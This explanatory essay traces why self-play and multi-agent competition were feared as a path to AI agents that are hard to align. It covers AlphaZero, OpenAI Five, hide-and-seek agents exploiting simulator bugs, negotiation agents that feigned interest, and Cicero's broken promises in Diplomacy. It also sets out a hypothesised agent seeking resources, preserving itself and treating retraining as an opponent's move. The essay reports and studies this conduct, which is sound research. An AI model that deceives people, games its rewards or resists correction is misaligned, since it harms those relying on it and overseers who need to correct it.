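# Why self-play and multi-agent competition were feared as a route to AI agents that are hard to align

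## The expected path to general AI and the worry it raised

Self-play trains an AI agent by having it compete against current or past copies of itself. Between about 2015 and 2020, many researchers expected self-play, and competition between agents in simulated worlds more generally, to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Some people working on AI safety worried that an agent whose whole ability came from beating rivals might be a capable strategist with aims of its own, which its builders might be unable to identify or change.

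### Learning from a game

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program that plays this game, called an agent, needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing its move in every position, such as taking both counters when two are left. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers determine the move. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that scores what it does, here +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives rewards, and the training program adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely.

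Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI and its research director at the time, explained in his 2018 MIT lecture, *Ilya Sutskever: OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, how an agent can learn by trial and error. The training method adds some randomness to the agent's actions and compares the result with the expected one. If the result is better, the method changes the network so that it takes those actions more often. Nobody has to know which move was the good one or point it out to the agent.

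In self-play, the policy starts from random moves and plays a copy of itself. It soon learns to take all the counters when one or two are left, which is the only move that wins immediately. Because the copy runs the same policy, the opponent improves by the same amount. A random opponent took both of the last two counters only half the time, but the improved opponent always does, so leaving two now always loses. Leaving three still works, since the opponent then has to leave one or two, so the policy shifts towards leaving three. That makes four and five good positions to move from and six a bad one, and the policy learns the same pattern for larger numbers of counters. Eventually it leaves a multiple of three whenever it can, so the first player always wins from ten counters.

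Researchers call this a *from-scratch agent* because no human showed it a game. They call the process a *multi-agent autocurriculum*, a sequence of ever harder challenges that arises because each agent must adapt to the others' improvement. The counter game is also *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so the players gain nothing by cooperating. Once the policy learns to leave multiples of three, further play between the copies cannot improve it.

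Most of today's capable systems begin differently, with *pretraining*, a long phase that builds general ability, usually by having a language model predict the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing. A shorter phase, *fine-tuning*, then adapts the model to particular tasks or standards of conduct. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Jan Leike, who became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, said that people usually look at several of the model's answers and pick the one they prefer, and that their choices become the training signal.

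*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In the counter game this is hardly a problem, because the designers want the system to win and reward it for winning. It becomes a problem when designers want something they cannot easily write down as a score.

### Why self-play looked like the road

Training a general intelligence requires choosing tasks for it to practise on and continually making them harder. Sutskever said in the MIT lecture that agents could provide this increasing difficulty for one another, because each agent's actions in a shared environment make it more difficult for the rest. *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) also records his point that an agent that plays its equal wins about half its games, whatever its level. This helps the agent learn, because always winning or always losing gives it almost no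 information about which of its moves made the difference.

Self-play was also attractive as a source of training data. Human examples are scarce and expensive, while a self-play system produces a new game each time it runs. In the abstract for *Meta Learning and Self Play*, a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, Sutskever wrote that self-play offered "a way of converting compute into data" and a potentially indefinite incentive for improvement. He expected compute, the processing power available for training, to become very cheap.

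Self-play had already produced strong results in games. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro trained a small network on backgammon by self-play, and it found strategies that experts had overlooked. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without learning from human games. OpenAI's agent for one-on-one Dota 2, a fast battle game with a large professional scene, went from random play to beating the world champion in perhaps five months, by Sutskever's account. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five soon extended the method to more games and to team play.

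One of Sutskever's examples came closer to the hoped-for general ability. OpenAI researchers put two simulated humanoid figures in a ring and rewarded each for pushing the other out. The figures started out unable to stand or balance, and learned something like wrestling from competition alone. The researchers then removed one figure and applied large random forces to the other, which kept its balance. Sutskever hoped to fine-tune such agents for useful work, but he told the ScaledML audience that nobody had done it yet. At MIT he called this the biggest open question in the research and conceded that it was "a little hard to control what the skills will be".

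Sutskever made bolder claims in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that OpenAI released or that became public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive. On 12 June 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman an update with a passage headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". He wrote that self-play among many agents "is magical" because the environment gives each agent exactly the right level of challenge, whatever the agents' intelligence, and an agent can meet that challenge only by outsmarting the competition. He added that children challenge one another, and that superintelligences of similar ability would do the same. He thought the "solution" to such an environment was to keep becoming more intelligent, without bound.

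A month later, on 12 July, he estimated that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough compute to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years of experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation".

These emails show what a leading researcher expected, but they are poor evidence that he was right. The July message was also a request for money, in which Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors and argued for much larger sums to follow. He predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that fool image-recognition systems, by the end of August. Neither happened. The message also contained a small piece of evidence against the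 claim about challenge. The Dota agent had beaten OpenAI's best tester, a player in the North American top 30, yet people could still defeat it "by playing weirdly". This was probably because an agent that trains against copies of itself practices only against the kinds of play those copies produce. Eight days later, Sutskever reported that the weakness was gone.

### The argument from human evolution

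Sutskever took the idea to a wider audience that winter. The programme of the *Metalearning Symposium* (2017) at NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference, lists a twenty-minute talk by him on 7 December called "Self-Play". According to *An observation on self-play*, an essay written after he returned to the subject of brain size in a 2024 address, the talk ended with a hypothesis about human origins. He proposed that once our ancestors' main problem was other members of the tribe, "less the lion and more the other humans", a slightly better brain gave an advantage over neighbours whose brains were improving too. He called the result an intelligence explosion on a biological timescale.

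In his 2018 MIT lecture, Sutskever attributed the human brain's rapid growth over the past two million years to standing in the tribe having become what mattered most for survival. He cited a paper on social apes and social birds, which evolved similar abilities even though their lineages diverged long ago and their brains are built very differently. If social life produced intelligence twice, it might do so again in a simulation. He expected a successful simulation to produce a society of agents with language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system.

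He then drew a conclusion that he labelled speculative. If a society of agents is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge, and if the rapid improvement seen in Dota carries over to it, then the competence of agents in that society should also rise very rapidly.

The argument depends heavily on both suppositions. Sutskever called the account of brain growth his own theory and joked about how little published science supported it. Even if it is correct, evolution worked on animals that already had bodies, kin and a world full of things to eat and avoid, and it is not obvious how much of that a simulation could leave out. The Dota result came from a single game with fixed rules and a clear winner. A society has neither, so the speed of learning in Dota is weak evidence of how fast agents would learn in a society.

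He also saw a path other than self-play. When someone in the MIT audience called the state of language generation abysmal, he agreed that it was far from great and added that simply scaling up existing models, the path the field later took, would "go surprisingly far".

### The worry, at the time and in hindsight

People at OpenAI were already familiar with concerns about unsafe AI in general when Sutskever made his case. In January 2016 he had discussed with Musk, Altman and Brockman a scenario in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and an unscrupulous group builds the unsafe kind first. He did not link any such danger to self-play in either of his 2017 emails. There seem to be few explicit warnings from before 2020 that competitive training in particular could produce misaligned agents, and the clearest came from Sutskever, who advocated it. At MIT, after describing his society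 of agents, he added that there would be "some alignment issue" in making sure that the agents behave as people want.

He thought the agents would more likely than not end up "dramatically smarter than us", so people would need a way to convey goals to them. As a remedy, he showed work by OpenAI's safety team on learning from human judgements. A person watches pairs of short clips and clicks on the better one, the system fits a reward function to the clicks, and reinforcement learning then maximises that function. About 500 clicks taught a simulated leg to do a backflip. He thought that the technical problem had to be solved and that choosing the right goals would be a harder, political problem. He raised these concerns in a talk that was otherwise hopeful, and he was relaxed about conflict between agents. He told a questioner that cooperation would be the winning strategy in a sufficiently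 open-ended game, because it benefits the agent that cooperates. This leaves open what happens when cooperation no longer benefits that agent.

Later statements were more direct. Richard Ngo's 2020 argument about how trained agents acquire their goals addressed the general problem. In 2021 DeepMind presented agents that had learned across a very large range of simulated games. While that line of research was still active, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, predicted under the post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* that the agents would be "very hard to align", because designers would have to express human values in the narrow formal language used to give the agents their goals.

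By the time the best-known versions of this worry appeared, the field had largely moved on to language models. On 5 December 2022, Jan Leike published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Its opening, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, lists five grounds for optimism. The first is that AI had developed in a direction more favourable to alignment than had once seemed likely. Leike wrote that a few years earlier, the path to AGI had appeared to run through reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch in many games and multi-agent environments. In his account, such agents would maximise simple scores such as survival or victory and "wouldn't know much about human values", and aligning them afterwards would have taken a great deal of effort.

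In a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, Altman contrasted language models with DeepMind's earlier work, in which agents played each other and tried "to deceive each other and kill each other" (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). He said that this "could have gone in a bad direction". He added that people can tell a model that understands language what values they would like it to follow, and that this already works a little.

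Both men were speaking in hindsight and explaining why their own company's current approach was safer. Altman's history is also selective. He places the work on agents deceiving and killing at DeepMind, but OpenAI had trained its own agents to fight each other in Dota, and his research director had called self-play a key path to AGI. Altman also did not hold the strongest form of the fear. In the same interview, he said that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". Their testimony shows that two people close to the work came to regard the older path as more dangerous, but it is much less clear how many of their colleagues thought so in 2017.

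### The fear as a chain of claims

None of these people set out the whole argument. Leike's version requires only a powerful agent with a crude objective and little grasp of what people value; the agent need not be deceitful. Altman's would be alarming even if the agent understood people perfectly, and perhaps more alarming in that case. *An observation on self-play*, also written in retrospect, adds that open-ended competition may leave agents with a "win at all costs" mentality. Together, these points form a chain of five claims.

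1. **Competition builds ability without limit.** Every improvement in one agent sets the others a harder problem, so progress needs neither human examples nor human teachers. This is Sutskever's promise taken at face value. It depends on the game having more to discover, which the game with ten counters soon does not.

2. **Competition rewards strategic conduct.** Nobody has to reward deception for an agent to learn it. If bluffing, hiding information or abandoning an ally wins more games, then a reward for winning makes those moves more likely.

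3. **The result resembles a rational economic actor.** A stock of tricks for one game is not yet a goal. The fear requires that broad enough competition turn the tricks into something more unified: an *expected-utility maximiser*, an agent whose choices can be described as maximising the probability-weighted value of outcomes. Such an agent would tend to seek resources and its own survival, since these help with almost any aim.

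4. **Its aims do not follow from its reward, and they resist correction.** The reward determines which behaviour training strengthens. It does not write a goal into the network. An agent that won its games by holding territory might go on seeking territory where that no longer serves the purpose its designers had in mind, and a good enough strategist might treat their attempt to retrain it as one more opponent's move.

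5. **It lacks human concepts.** An agent that has met only copies of itself has had no occasion to learn what people mean by a promise, an injury or a fair share. Its designers could not simply tell it what they want. They would first have to give it the ideas in which to understand the request.

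## How competition builds ability without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaZero is probably the purest case of an agent that learns from scratch, since it starts with only the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours of training.

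### The AlphaZero loop

The counter game from the previous section is small enough that we can work through the method by hand. Suppose four counters are left, so taking one wins and taking two loses. An untrained AlphaZero would discover this as follows.

1. The network receives the position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a prediction of the result between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Before training these numbers are more or less arbitrary, say 0.5 for each move and a prediction of 0.
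2. A search improves on this guess by looking ahead. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, follows many possible continuations. At each position it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good predictions so far, and that it has seldom tried. Continuations that begin by taking one counter keep turning out well, so the search visits them more and more. Suppose it ends with 90% of its visits on taking one and 10% on taking two. These shares are the improved move probabilities.
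3. The program picks its move according to those shares, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. Suppose the player who faced four counters wins.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that its guess moves closer to what the search found and its prediction moves closer to the actual result. The next games use the adjusted network.

The adjustment reduces a single number, the loss:

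$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the predicted result and $z$ the actual one, so the first term is the squared error of the prediction, which is $(1-0)^2 = 1$ in the example. The middle term compares the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and it is smallest when the two agree. In the example it is $-(0.9 \log 0.5 + 0.1 \log 0.5) \approx 0.69$, and it would fall to about 0.33 if the network learned to output 0.9 and 0.1. The last term adds up the squares of all the adjustable numbers in the network, written $\theta$, and multiplies the sum by a constant $c$. This discourages extreme values and so makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

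The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it. Training teaches the network to produce the search's results immediately, so the next search starts from better guesses and can be used on harder questions. Training on real results keeps the network's predictions tied to how games actually end.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks, so AlphaZero could play a great many games in a day. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also independently discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings.

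### Why practice against oneself can be enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, there is good reason to expect an agent trained only against itself to do well against other opponents. The reason goes back to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

Let $A$ be a table of what the first player wins for every combination of choices, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' strategies, which may mix several choices with fixed probabilities. For any such game with finitely many choices,

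$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; V.$$

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best reply. The middle is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Since these are equal, the game has a value $V$, and two strategies that achieve it form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

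So "playing well" has a meaning here that doesn't depend on the opponent. If self-play finds an equilibrium strategy, no opponent, however unusual, can push the agent's average result below $V$. The theorem proves that such a strategy exists, but not that a particular training method will find it in a game as large as Go, where even very strong programs have lost to unusual opponents.

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the game is still zero-sum. In one such game, each player points at one of the other two. If two players point at each other, each wins 1 and the third loses 2; otherwise everyone gets 0. It is an equilibrium for all three to point at random, and each then averages 0. But if two players always point at each other, the third loses 2 every time, whatever strategy it uses, including pointing at random.

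*Mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, have a similar problem. It appears even when two players' interests agree completely. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to keep to the same side. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An agent that learned to drive among copies of itself could settle on the left and never crash, then crash into the first driver it met from a population that settled on the right, because their strategies belong to different equilibria. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

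Most of the famous results come from games that are two-player and zero-sum, or close to it. Dota 2 has ten players, but they form two teams with opposite interests, so it is roughly a two-player zero-sum game as long as each team acts as one player. The society of agents that Sutskever imagined doesn't fit this description, because it includes trade and politics among many agents.

### Going round in circles

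Even in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can train for a long time without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose an agent trains only against its latest version, which always plays rock. The best reply is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, which looks like progress, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

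Now suppose the agent chooses the move that scores best against its whole record of past play. If the record contains $R$ rocks, $P$ papers and $S$ scissors, then rock's total score against it is $S-P$, paper's is $R-S$ and scissors' is $P-R$. Starting from a single rock, the agent plays paper twice, and then paper and scissors score equally. If it breaks ties by choosing the move it has used less, it then plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. After six rounds the record contains 1 rock, 2 papers and 3 scissors. After 15 rounds the counts are 4, 5 and 6, and after 303 rounds they are 100, 101 and 102, which is nearly a third each.

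Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the mix of moves across the whole record approaches an equilibrium. The latest version still repeats single moves in long, predictable runs, so to be safe from exploitation an agent has to choose its moves at random in the proportions of that mix.

The choice of opponents also matters in more complicated games. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) reports on the simulated wrestling that Sutskever described in his talks. The researchers varied which versions of the opponent each wrestler met in training, then matched the trained wrestlers against one another. Human-shaped wrestlers that had trained only against the latest version won 25% of these matches on average, while those that had met versions from the more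 recent half of the training history won 63%. Four-legged wrestlers, called ants, did best when they met versions from the whole history, winning 50% compared with 34% for those trained only against the latest version. The researchers suspected that early ants were still useful opponents, whereas an untrained humanoid just falls over.

OpenAI Five, the successor to the one-on-one Dota agent, used a version of this remedy. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had it play 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. This was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle the rest. Each old version had a score that determined how often it appeared. The score fell when the current agent won and stayed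 the same when the old version won, so versions that could still win kept appearing. In matches, however, OpenAI Five played its latest policy rather than an average of all its policies, so Robinson's proof doesn't apply to it.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level, trained against a league of agents. According to Berner and colleagues, each agent trained to beat certain subsets of the others. Some agents, called exploiters, served only to find weaknesses in the main ones. This exposed the main agents to strategies that their own copies might never have produced. AlphaStar's training also used recordings of human games, for example to guide the order in which it put up buildings, so it did not learn from scratch.

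### Skills that nobody rewarded

Supporters of self-play were especially impressed by the behaviour that very simple rewards produced. Besides the wrestling, Bansal and colleagues set up a race to opposite goals, a game in which one figure blocks another's way, and a penalty shoot-out. The figures included a humanoid with 17 powered joints and an ant with 8. An agent received +1,000 for winning and −1,000 for losing, with a few refinements, such as an extra 500 for a goalkeeper that saved the shot and touched the ball.

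A figure that cannot stand will almost never win by accident, so the researchers also rewarded basics such as standing and moving forward. They phased these rewards out over roughly the first 10–15% of training, and after that the agents learned from winning and losing. Blockers raised an arm, and their opponents learned to duck under it. Kickers darted left and right in front of the goalkeeper before shooting. One wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. When the researchers kept the early rewards throughout training, the agents' behaviour was much duller. The wrestlers stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal. Agents trained mainly to win beat them easily.

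OpenAI Five showed what competition could do at a much larger scale. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and requires around 20,000 decisions from the agent, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess, and each team can see only part of the map. The network had around 159 million adjustable numbers and trained for about 180 days over a ten-month period. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), though the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams accounted for its 42 losses.

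OpenAI Five never trained on human games, but human knowledge shaped its training in other ways. It played with only 17 of Dota's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. Team members used their own experience of the game to choose reward signals for things like collecting resources and losing characters. Berner and colleagues say these signals were important for successful training. The claim that progress needs "neither human examples nor human teachers" is therefore too strong for Dota, though it is nearly true for AlphaZero.

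Hide-and-seek had a much simpler reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so.

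At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the shelter walls. After only another 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

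The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and carry it along. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything.

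Other agents found different flaws. Some hiders left the play area altogether, using boxes as shields. Exploiting a mistake in the physics earns the same reward as using a ramp cleverly, so agents learn to do both. This makes the results more impressive as evidence that competition can uncover new strategies, but it also gives less reason to think designers can control which strategies agents learn.

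Hide-and-seek is also a poor example of ability growing without limit. When Baker and colleagues varied the starting conditions less, fewer of the six stages appeared. They thought the environment would probably not produce a seventh stage even with full variation.

### From one game to general intelligence

The more ambitious proposals were meant to remove that ceiling. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a player alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The player solves this by placing stones all along the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. When a second player starts placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have been studying for millennia.

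Leibo and colleagues use multi-agent autocurricula to address what they call the "problem problem", which is that researchers have to keep inventing new environments for agents to learn from, and this is slow. In a multi-agent autocurriculum, the agents create new challenges for each other. Leibo and colleagues also extend the idea to cooperation. People who share a fishery may agree to punish anyone who takes too much, but then each would prefer that someone else do the punishing. Solving one social problem creates another, so the group has to keep adapting.

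Leibo and colleagues warn that an autocurriculum can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and when they ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, they answer "Perhaps not." Other animals also compete with one another, but none has accumulated innovation on anything like the human scale. The paper attributes the difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets people build on old discoveries instead of losing and relearning them. If that is right, Sutskever's account of human evolution leaves out something important. Competition for standing can't be the whole explanation, because apes also compete for standing in their groups.

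Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wanted to automate even more of the process. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) calls the usual approach "manual" because researchers invent the components of intelligence and then try to fit them together. The paper contrasts this with an AI-generating algorithm that would produce general AI by itself. It would learn three things that people normally design: the network's structure, its learning rule, and its training environments. Clune considered the environments the hardest and least studied part.

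His example is POET, an algorithm he and his colleagues had used to train simulated robots on obstacle courses. POET makes slightly altered copies of courses that a robot can already handle and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. It also moves robots between courses, so a robot that has learned something useful on one course can replace a robot that is stuck on another. This often led to much better performance.

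Clune thought this path more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he stressed his uncertainty. He argued that learned components tend to outperform hand-designed ones once there is enough computing power, as had happened in computer vision. He also argued that evolution had already produced general intelligence by a simple, unguided process. That shows such a process can work, but not how much computation it would take to repeat. Clune admitted that evolution had used an unfathomable amount, and that he did not know what reward would make a generator produce useful environments indefinitely. POET itself could only vary things like the roughness of the ground and the size of the gaps and obstacles.

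He also raised the possibility that the process would create an intelligence too alien for people to communicate with. He answered that a truly general intelligence could presumably learn to communicate with us, with effort on both sides. This leaves open the question of what it would want.

### Abilities that stayed inside their games

The main objection is that these agents became extremely good at particular games and at little else. AlphaZero is general in that the same algorithm works for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so what one learned about chess did not help another learn Go.

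Researchers who looked for transfer found some, but it was limited. Bansal and colleagues measured how long agents stayed up in the balance test that Sutskever described. Under the weakest force, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent that had learned to walk alone. Under the strongest force, the figures were 123 and 95. The advantage is real, but wrestling is largely practice at staying upright when pushed, so the new task was quite close to the old one.

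Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. The agents did slightly better than agents starting from scratch on three of them, which involved remembering a location, locking boxes in the right order, and placing boxes on marked sites. On a fourth, counting boxes that had moved out of sight, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained by exploring for novelty. Hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, but on the fifth task, building a shelter around an object, they learned more slowly than agents starting from scratch and finished no better. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse.

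DeepMind's XLand was the most serious attempt to answer the objection. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes this simulator, which could generate an enormous number of 3D worlds and games for up to three players. A player's goal is a combination of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere", and the player earns reward for every moment the combination is true. Hide-and-seek takes one relation for each side, with the seeker rewarded for seeing the hider and the hider rewarded for not being seen. The agent receives its goal as an input, so a single network can play games it was not trained on.

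During training, a program kept choosing new tasks to suit the agents' current abilities, and each generation of agents learned from the one before and then played against it. One agent trained on about 700,000 different games and could then play Capture the Flag, which wasn't among them. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve. When it didn't know what to do, it often tried things out until it reached a state that satisfied its goal. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task could greatly improve its performance, while training from scratch on the same task often failed completely.

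This is much broader than anything AlphaZero or the hide-and-seek agents could do, and it weakens the claim that agents trained this way can only learn one game. But the agents' range was still tightly limited. An agent can earn some reward in a task without doing it well, and every test used the same physics, the same few shapes and colours, and goals written in the same small vocabulary, so even new games were made of familiar parts. Competition also doesn't explain all of the breadth. Many XLand games were cooperative, and Stooke and colleagues found that changing the choice of tasks during training was particularly important. Some of the breadth came from a curriculum produced by a program that people had designed, which is closer to Clune's proposal than to pure self-play.

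DeepMind's later agents were more capable, but they were trained differently. Its Adaptive Agent of 2023, which trained in an expanded version of XLand, could work out unfamiliar tasks there in a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people. In 2025 DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which can follow instructions in commercial video games it has not trained on. SIMA 2 improves partly through its own practice, but it is built on the language model Gemini and learned from recordings of people playing, so its breadth doesn't show what competition can do without human examples. The same is true of recent work that uses self-play to improve language models.

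## What competition rewards: bluffing, defection and collusion

The hide-and-seek agents learned to lock ramps in place because it helped them win, and in many games deceiving the other side also helps. Bluffing requires private information, so AlphaZero could not learn to bluff from chess or Go, where both players can see the whole board.

### How a reward for winning teaches bluffing

A very small version of poker shows how this happens. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first player draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and keeps it hidden. This player can fold, losing the chip, or bet one more. If the first player bets, the second can fold, losing one chip, or match the bet. After a matched bet, the first player wins two chips with a high card and loses two with a low card.

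Suppose the first player is an agent that bets only on high cards and folds low ones. An opponent that learns this will fold to every bet. The agent then wins one chip half the time and loses one the other half, so it breaks even on average. If random exploration during training leads the agent to bluff by betting on a low card, the opponent folds and the agent wins a chip instead of losing one, so training makes that bet more likely. But if the agent bluffs too often, the opponent does better by matching its bets, and bluffing starts to lose.

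Let $b$ be the probability that the agent bets on a low card. The agent averages $b$ chips per hand against an opponent that always folds to a bet, and $(1-b)/2$ against one that always matches. The two averages are equal at $b = 1/3$, where the agent averages a third of a chip whatever the opponent does. This is the highest average it can guarantee, whereas an agent that never bluffs can guarantee only 0.

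The agent can average more than a third of a chip per hand if it knows how its opponent plays. It should bluff with every low card against an opponent that always folds, which wins it a chip every hand. It should never bluff against one that always matches, and it then averages half a chip. A policy that can identify its opponent from earlier hands will therefore collect more reward, so training an agent only to win chips also favours modelling opponents and exploiting their weaknesses.

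The same incentive exists outside card games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a used-car seller who knows more about the car than the buyer does. The seller gains by protecting that advantage, so the buyer can't just take the seller's word. The report also cites a simulated financial market in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a benchmark, misleading other traders about market conditions.

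### Negotiators that feigned interest

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook, found something similar in negotiations held in ordinary English. Two players had to split a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each player, but the two players had different values for the individual items, and neither could see the other's. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

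The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then had a copy of this network practise against the original, rewarding the copy for the points it scored. The original stayed fixed, because when both networks learned, their messages drifted away from human language. Before each message, some versions also drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score.

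The version with both reward training and planning averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2. In one negotiation with a person, two hats were worth five points each to the network and everything else was worth nothing. It first asked for the hats and the four books, leaving the person only the ball. When the person refused, it offered to take just the hats. The person accepted, and the network scored 10 points to the person's 6. Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

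They also explained why reward might have this effect. The people in the data were generally honest, so a network trained to imitate them is unlikely to send deceptive messages. Training a network to maximise points can make such messages more likely if they lead to better deals.

The evidence for deception is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of feigned interest but did not count them or compare their frequency with the imitator's or with people's. People commonly ask for too much and then concede when they haggle, so the network may have learned some of this from the human examples.

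The tougher tactics also worked less well on people. The network with reward training and planning reached a deal in only 57% of its negotiations with people, compared with 77% for the imitator. With failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 4.6 points to the imitator's 4.7. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on its training partner, the one opponent it had been rewarded for beating, but made people walk away.

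### Cicero and the argument over honesty

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later built a program called Cicero to play Diplomacy, a game in which deception is central. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support to a neighbour and attack instead. Cicero combined a language model trained on human games with a planning system trained partly through self-play.

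*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its makers said they had trained it to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. To do this, they had it base its messages on the moves it was currently planning. They also said it would never intentionally backstab an ally, though it might change its plans.

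Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this in their survey *AI Deception*, using Meta's own game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero reported back to Germany. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception. They also found cases in which Cicero broke agreements that no longer helped it win.

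The two sides disagree partly about what honesty requires. Basing messages on current plans should prevent many lies about the next move, but it doesn't make Cicero keep a promise once a better move appears. A player who relied on that promise suffers whether Cicero lied or changed its plan later. The England case is harder to defend, because Cicero had already discussed a conflicting plan with Germany when it made its promise to England.

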